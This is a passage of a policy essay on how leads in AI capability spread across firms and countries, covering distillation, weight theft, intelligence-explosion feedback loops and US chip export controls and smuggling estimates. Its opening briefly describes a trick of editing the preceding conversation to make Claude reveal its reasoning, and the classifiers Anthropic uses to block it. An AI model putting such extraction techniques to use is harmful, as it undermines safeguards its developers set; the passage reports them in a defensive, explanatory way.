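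The companies have therefore relied more on engineering. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. As 许 describes the methods, developer accounts opened after 31 August can no longer edit the conversation that precedes the model's reasoning, a common trick for making Claude reveal it. Classifiers (models that sort requests) block other attempts to extract the reasoning, and persistent offenders get lower usage limits and pay for blocked requests. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue, amounting to trillions of tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), and urged other companies to follow, since distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model. By late November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI and Anthropic had also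 tightened their limits on training outside models on their outputs, but stopped short of a general ban.

A cut of 90 to 99 percent could still leave enough exchanges for useful distillation. Applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, it would leave between 1.5 and 15 million, and MiniMax's whole campaign in February was 13 million. Anthropic also found that distillation gives significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The effect of the cut will be clearer once there are Chinese models trained on data gathered after the autumn of 2026. If they are no further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro was, either the distillers found a workaround or they needed Claude less than Anthropic thought.

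The US government has done little. Uren was scornful of the measures it proposed in April 2026, which included sharing information and promising to explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. He doubts the government will risk its wider trade relationship with China to do more.

### Theft

A lead spreads fastest when someone steals a model's weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is a one-terabyte file, which an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in 22 hours. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

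Methods are slower to steal and harder to use, but people do steal them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

A border does little to slow the spread of a lead through stolen weights, and it may well speed it up. An American company caught running a competitor's stolen weights would face an injunction and probably prosecutions. A foreign company's government could protect it, or could have ordered the theft itself. The border can still limit the thief's access to chips for running the model.

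### Independent rediscovery

Followers also discover some of the leader's ideas independently. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Rediscovery is common when several well-equipped teams work on the same problem. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

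A border only indirectly affects how quickly a follower can work out what the leader did, through the chips and people available to the follower and, during a takeoff, the AI available too. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research a hundred times faster. A follower with only human researchers needs as many months as before to work out what the leader did, and by then the result is obsolete. If the follower's own AI is almost as good, copying speeds up too, and may stay easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. Today's American followers would start with better models than Chinese followers, and that difference matters more in a steeper takeoff.

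### Three feedback loops

The argument so far has treated the takeoff as a matter of software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Better algorithms raise effective compute without new chips. Better chip technology gives more computing for the same money or energy, and producing more chips adds computing power.

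A software intelligence explosion is driven only by better algorithms. In the paper's terms, an AI-technology intelligence explosion also involves better chips, and a full-stack one adds chip production, including the necessary factories and power. The paper estimates that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits. It also argues that the two broader types could still happen if the software explosion stalled, starting more gradually but eventually becoming very fast.

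| Loop | Time for one round today | Smallest unit that could run it | Country or bloc it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Days to months | One company with enough chips | United States |
| Software and chip technology | A year or more | A semiconductor supply chain | United States with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |
| All of industry | Several years | A very large economy | China, or a broad bloc around the United States |

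The paper predicts that a software explosion would by default concentrate power in one company or country, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries. The table assigns countries according to where AI models, chips, manufacturing and electricity generation are now. American companies own the best models and most of the chips that run them. No country makes advanced chips alone. China does more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing, compared with about a sixth for the United States, and generates over twice as much electricity.

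A company takeoff is most likely in the software loop, because the leader doesn't need to deal with domestic rivals. The takeoff becomes national only if knowledge leaks to those rivals quickly enough. With chip technology, the leader needs partners, most of them foreign. It could try to replace ASML's machines with its own, but ASML's know-how took decades to build, and much of it is not on any computer that an outsider could reach. ASML could also wait a few months and make a deal with the runner-up. This loop is therefore more likely to produce a takeoff by a bloc than by a single country. If all of industry has to grow, a company with better software but few factories might have to share the gains with whoever owns the factories, and the process would probably be slow enough for a six-month lag to matter much less.

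These loops can also follow one another. An American company could lead the software phase and then level off, and China could then close the gap in software while building robots and power plants faster. Or the company's head start could be large enough to carry over into industry before anyone caught up. The outcome depends mostly on how much progress the software loop yields before it levels off, which is unknown.

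### The case against a national lead

Critics of the idea of a national takeoff can argue that a lead either spreads to firms everywhere or stays inside one company. Open weights and distillation already carry capability across the Pacific within months. If the leading company closes those channels by keeping its best model for internal use, it also shuts out its domestic competitors. Companies do not exempt domestic rivals from restrictions on access. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude.

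Commerce makes it harder for one country to pull ahead. An American company with a very good model earns more by selling it in Germany and Japan as well as at home, and a German manufacturer that rents the model gets the same help as one in Ohio. Unless the leading company outgrows everyone by itself, the United States pulls ahead only if something lets other American firms share in the gains but keeps foreign firms from doing so.

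Open weights may not keep spreading a lead across borders, because publishing them is a choice. A government that already controls its researchers' holidays could also stop them from publishing a model. A delay that is harmless now would be serious in a takeoff.

A firm's secrets leak through its staff, mainly to other firms in the same country. A company can quickly cut off everyone's access to its product, but in California it cannot stop its engineers from taking a job at a nearby competitor. This is probably the best reply to the critics, although it may not last. As AI does more of the research, fewer people understand the methods, and engineers who leave take less knowledge with them.

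The government could slow the spread of a lead abroad by restricting foreign sales and chip exports while leaving the domestic market open. Restricting only foreign access is difficult, however. In June 2026 the United States put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted them by the end of the month. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. The controls were meant to keep the lead in the country, but they also kept it from spreading to other American firms.

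## How chip export controls work

The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than a month, but the United States has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022. The chip controls are its main tool for keeping Chinese AI companies behind. An export control usually requires the seller to get a licence first, and rarely forbids a sale outright. For AI chips, the licence comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. Whether a seller needs a licence, and how likely BIS is to grant one, depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it.

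### Why a few governments can stop the supply

At several stages of making an advanced AI chip, two or three companies supply nearly the whole world. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography (circuit-printing) machines, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of the other specialised equipment. American companies make most of the software engineers use to lay out the circuits. Besides TSMC's factories, the supply depends on SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, which make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

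A government that can stop any one of these stages can stop the finished chip, even if its own companies could never make the chip alone. Getting around the block is much harder, because a country must replace every stage its opponents control. This lets a handful of governments hold up the whole supply, but it also gives Washington's allies and their equipment makers bargaining power. The block applies only to the most advanced chips, and China can make weaker ones with machines it already has.

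### Scoring a chip

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the result varies with the length, the highest one counts. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the result is the same. The strictest chip category, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that.

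A manufacturer could easily evade a limit based on TPP alone by dividing one large chip into several small ones that each fall below 4,800. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

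A milder category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips, those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall just outside these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed licences for the H20 anyway, and in July Nvidia reported that the government had promised to grant them. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a company directly, so a chip below every published threshold may still need a licence.

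### Where the chip goes and who owns the buyer

American export rules sort countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules count Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules name Macau separately. Sellers need a licence to send the strongest chips to countries in D:5 and to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They don't need one for an ordinary sale to a Japanese company in Japan or a British company in Britain.

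If a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, the seller needs a licence to supply it with controlled chips anywhere outside the United States. An Alibaba subsidiary in Tokyo therefore cannot buy H200s as freely as a Japanese company in the same city.

BIS reviews licence applications under different policies. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good reason. Under case-by-case review, it weighs the circumstances of each sale, with no default answer. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of approval for many destinations outside D:5, provided that the buyer did not belong to a company from an embargoed country. Moving a chip from one policy to another can change trade a great deal without changing who needs a licence.

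### Chips made outside the United States

A country's export rules normally apply to goods that leave its own territory, but H200 chips are made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to certain goods made elsewhere. It covers items that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Almost all advanced chips qualify because the factories that make them use American tools. A qualifying item needs a licence if the rule covers its destination or buyer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide.

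The United States first used the rule heavily in 2020, against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Huawei was on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that need a licence for goods others may be able to buy freely. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to the list, a total of 13 entities. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) needed a BIS licence before sending chips to any of them. This applied even if the foundry was in Taiwan, the designer was in China and no American company took part in the sale.

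A foundry may not know who is behind an order. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* tightened the checks required of foundries and chip packagers. They must now presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in category 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. They can overcome the presumption if the designer has the right approval, or if the finished chip has too few transistors to be a leading AI processor (the H200 has about 80 billion). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives one such limit, for chips without high-bandwidth memory, as 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

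### Memory and machines

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor. Without it, an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. A Chinese company that could make a good processor but not the memory would still depend on foreign suppliers. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore extended the controls to HBM sold separately.

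The same rule covered chipmaking equipment. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new entries and eight revised ones on the control list for memory, equipment and related software and technology. BIS also added 140 entities to the Entity List. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) describes a new marking, Footnote 5, that brings more foreign-made equipment under American rules if it is going to certain listed companies. BIS exempted equipment from some countries that have their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

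Export controls on chips take effect faster than controls on the equipment used to make them. Blocking a shipment of H200s leaves the buyer with less computing power within months. If a lithography machine is blocked instead, this year's training runs are unaffected, but the buyer loses all the chips the machine would have made over its working life. In a takeoff that begins soon and lasts six months, the chips already installed would matter most. Equipment would matter more in a takeoff that lasts several years or begins in the 2030s.

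### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered China, and BIS extended it to Macau in January 2023. It controlled only chips that both reached the 4,800 performance threshold and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance as its controlled A100 but a slower connection of 400 gigabytes a second. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and the help Americans could give advanced chip factories in China.

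In October 2023 BIS removed the connection-speed test and added one based on performance density, which brought the A800 under the controls. It extended the licence requirement to the wider country groups and introduced the headquarters test. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS (2023) disagreed but simplified the calculations. It also defended acting quickly, arguing that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts.

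After the December 2024 controls on memory and equipment, the outgoing Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for the strongest chips everywhere outside the United States, with exceptions that in effect sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. Licence applications for China and the other embargoed countries were still presumed denied. Each of the roughly 120 countries in between was allowed 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s, and companies there could get more by meeting security conditions.

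The rule would also have required a large American cloud company using its general authorisation to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. It put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations under export control for the first time. Open-weight models were exempt.

Hardly any of the rule took effect. Companies were generally due to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days earlier, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed on the books for another eighteen months, which caused trouble later.

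### H200s for China and the May 2026 guidance

On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for China by moving some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

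The seller must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that production for China will not use foundry capacity needed for American orders. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. Total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

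Under the 50 percent cap, if Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, which is a very large amount of computing power. But American customers can also buy B200s and later chips, which the cap does not count, so China's share of all new computing power would be well below half of America's. Chips exported from Taiwan or Singapore don't qualify for the relaxed policy, so even an H200 made in Taiwan has to go through the United States first.

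Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad got no such relief. By the spring, some exporters wondered whether sales to them needed licences at all, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the strongest chips into its worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was not enforcing. On 31 May 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test had applied since 17 November 2023 and still did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interprets this as resolving an ambiguity, not as a new restriction. BIS added that legitimate data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice".

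### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company could rent H200s even if it could not buy them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and repeated this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally buy chips and let a company in Beijing train a model on them, as long as the chips themselves were not for that company.

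BIS changed this on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, following an executive order, but it covers ordinary AI chips. It requires a licence to send these chips to a data centre if the sender knows it will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

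The rule covers data centres "wherever located", based on where the customer is headquartered. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described data centres located in embargoed countries. Johnson also wrote that companies with pending chip sales had 90 days to get licences. In the rule, that deadline is 17 February 2027 and applies to data centres that already served such customers before the rule was published.

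"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. This is a low threshold for training. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, each with about the same TPP as an H200, so that cluster would be 2.7 times the limit. Linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as one system, are counted together. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites without reaching the threshold anywhere. Training one large model across them would be hard, because the chips must constantly exchange results, and a network built for that would probably make the sites count as linked. Running many separate copies of a finished model would be much easier. That could matter in a takeoff, when copies working in parallel might do much of the research.

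The rule also applies to chips already abroad if a data centre later starts renting them to covered customers. Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt. A Chinese company may have a better chance of renting chips in Tokyo than of buying them there, because BIS reviews these rental licences case by case but applies a presumption of denial to purchases. The requirement covers exports and transfers abroad, so it still doesn't seem to apply to a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States.

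BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements. It also narrowed the ways foundries can overcome the presumption about a chip's purpose, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

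BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, at the same time. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the new provisions. Some of the disputes may be about earlier data-centre deals, because BIS made claims about their legality that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

### Checking a sale

The table shows how the rules in force at the start of December 2026 apply to invented sales. In each sale, the buyer is not on the Entity List and BIS has not sent the seller a separate letter.

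| Sale | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B200s to a company in China | Yes, presumption of denial | Too powerful for the January 2026 policy |
| H200s from the United States to a company in China | Yes, case by case | Within the January 2026 limits, if the seller meets the conditions |
| H200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Yes, presumption of denial | Headquarters test |
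| H200s to a Japanese company for its own use in Japan | No | Neither the destination nor the owner is covered |
| H200s to a Malaysian company for its own use in Malaysia | Yes | Destination added in November 2026 |
| H200s to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, for American customers | No, but the exporter must report | Exemption for American headquarters |
| 1,000 H200s to the same data centre, for a Chinese company to train models on | Yes, case by case | Above 12 million TPP |

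Someone checking a real sale would have to trace who owns every party and find out who will actually use the chips. These facts may be hard to establish even when the law is clear, especially if a buyer has reasons to hide them.

### The Affiliates Rule and two bills

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. That November it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce between the US and China.

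The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for H200s than for goods that unlisted companies can buy freely, such as less advanced equipment and spare parts. A Chinese-owned subsidiary already needs a licence for H200s under the headquarters test, whether or not its parent is on the Entity List.

Congress has also considered writing stricter controls into law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) by 369 to 22. It would let BIS license remote access itself, not only shipments to the data centres that provide it. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment and would press allied countries to match American restrictions. BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the November rule and did not rely on either bill. Bills that have not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

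### A line around countries

These rules treat all American AI companies alike. OpenAI, Meta and a new start-up can each buy as many chips for use in the United States as they can pay for. If one of them bought most of Nvidia's output, the export rules would not reserve any for the others. The conditions on H200 sales protect American customers as a group from losing chips to China. The Entity List does single out individual companies, such as Z.ai, which BIS added in January 2025, but it lists foreign companies, so it does not distinguish between American ones such as Anthropic and xAI.

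If the controls work, they make foreign companies lag further behind the leading American company without changing the lag between American companies. Suppose the second American company is two months behind the leader, and the controls increase the best foreign company's lag from nine months to twelve. If the steep phase of the leader's takeoff lasted ten months, it would end before the best foreign company reached the point where that phase started, while the second American company would take part in most of it.

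Chip export controls favour a bloc of countries at least as much as the United States alone, since companies from Japan and Britain can buy the same chips for use at home without a licence. Ownership also matters. An American company can supply its data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the centre serves American customers, but a Chinese company needs one even for its office in Tokyo.

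## Checking whether the chip controls hold

Chinese AI companies have five ways to get computing power despite the controls. They can buy smuggled chips, rent chips in data centres abroad, build data centres in the United States, buy chips under an American licence, or use chips made in China. Smuggling breaks American law, and since November 2026 a data centre abroad has generally needed licensed chips to serve a large Chinese customer. The other three are legal, so even perfect enforcement would leave Chinese companies with a good deal of computing power.

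The estimates below are mostly in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100. An H200 also counts as about one, and a B200 as roughly 2.3.

### Smuggling in the trade statistics

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 4 December 2026) gives the highest recent estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. A chip draws about 1 to 2 kilowatts once its share of the surrounding equipment is included, so 1.5 gigawatts means 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. The range is wide because newer chips use more power, but they also do more work, so the amount of compute is less uncertain than the number of chips. The same 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.5 million H100s at 1 kilowatt each, or 750,000 B200s at 2 kilowatts each, which are equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s.

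The estimate comes partly from private sources and partly from SemiAnalysis counting far more AI chips leaving the factories than it can find in data centres outside China. The public part of the estimate uses trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China.

A gap like that can arise without any smuggling. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. Suppose a Taiwanese company sends an ordinary office server to a distributor in Malaysia, who sells it to a customer in Shanghai. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan, and both are correct. The customs category also includes general-purpose servers, which China can buy freely. Nanos and colleagues note that the American and Taiwanese figures don't match either.

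They therefore looked at prices. The Indonesian and Malaysian trade averages $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which they think only AI servers could explain. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the United States. Licensed H200s should not be the reason, since those must ship from the United States.

In the public statistics for 2026, Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of this trade, much of it direct imports into China. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy 220,000 chips, which would draw at most 0.44 gigawatts. So the 2026 trade data account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must have arrived earlier or by routes these statistics don't cover, such as re-export from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source. SemiAnalysis sells the details to subscribers, so outsiders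 cannot easily check them.

A narrower comparison suggests the same thing. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Servers that stopped in another country on the way could account for some of the difference.

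### Smuggling in court cases and on the black market

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) relies on indictments and investigative journalism to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute at the time, and roughly as much as xAI had.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and blended them. The first method started with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling had been discovered. It based that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The result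 was about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result was about 700,000.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the known total. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, but they say the front company had no room to store or use what it was buying. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

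The think tank CNAS (2025) made an earlier estimate for 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | about 100,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Up to late 2026 | 750,000 to 1.5 million | about 1.5 to 1.7 million |

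The first three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model to estimate black-market sales. SemiAnalysis used different data and covered most of a different year. If Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is right, smuggling would have had to roughly double in 2026 to reach the SemiAnalysis figure. The jump in server prices makes that possible, but Epoch AI may also have missed more of the earlier trade than it assumed.

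### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Investigators want to know what happened to the other 50,000 or so. Some may be in storage or at other sites, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none reached China.

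The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing the chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. A chip designer cannot fully control who gets its chips when other companies build and sell the servers.

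Malaysia and Singapore have since stepped up their own investigations. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, and an audit by Megaspeed to account for its restricted chips. Smugglers can also bypass large cloud companies. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks, found restricted chips reaching China through university purchases.

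On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is credible because Nvidia had a lot to lose by making it, but it doesn't help decide between estimates of 300,000 and 1.6 million smuggled chips.

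Better evidence may have to come from the chips themselves. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed a researcher at the Georgetown research centre CSET about location verification, or methods for establishing where a chip is. A regulator that reliably knew where chips were could count the missing ones instead of inferring their number from customs records.

### Chips that never enter China

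At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were also using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, intending to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

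TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed made a business of renting chips to Chinese technology companies. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The November rule may already be reducing the rented part. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for such projects.

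Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. In a letter dated 12 November, senators asked the Commerce Department to address gaps involving American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, EconoTimes reports. There is no good public estimate of how much compute China gets this way. Statistics based on where chips are count any such data centre towards the American total, so they understate how much compute Chinese companies can use.

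In a takeoff, rented chips would be much less dependable than smuggled ones. A Chinese company can train a model in a foreign data centre and copy the weights home, after which it no longer needs the data centre for training. Renting can therefore help China stay close to the frontier before a takeoff. But if thousands of copies of the model are doing AI research, the company needs chips to run them every day, and the government of the country where it rents them could cut it off.

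### Chips sold with permission

Licensed sales could be larger than smuggling. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Some approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

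If all these chips were H200s, they would add about 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) had calculated that the January policy could permit up to a million chips. But the approvals, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, are listed as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Beijing can also block sales that Washington allows. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip.

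### Chips made in China

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would match the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents expected from Nvidia. Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

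Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
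| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or 16 percent, use Chinese HBM. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding its HBM production from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI projects that if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM, it would make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China could supply would raise that to about 11 percent.

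As memory becomes less scarce, chipmaking equipment will matter more. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects the gap to last through 2030. Huawei is trying to get round this. It bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools, both to use and to reverse-engineer, and set up a toolmaker called SiCarrier to copy foreign machines, according to an earlier SemiAnalysis report on Huawei's chip production.

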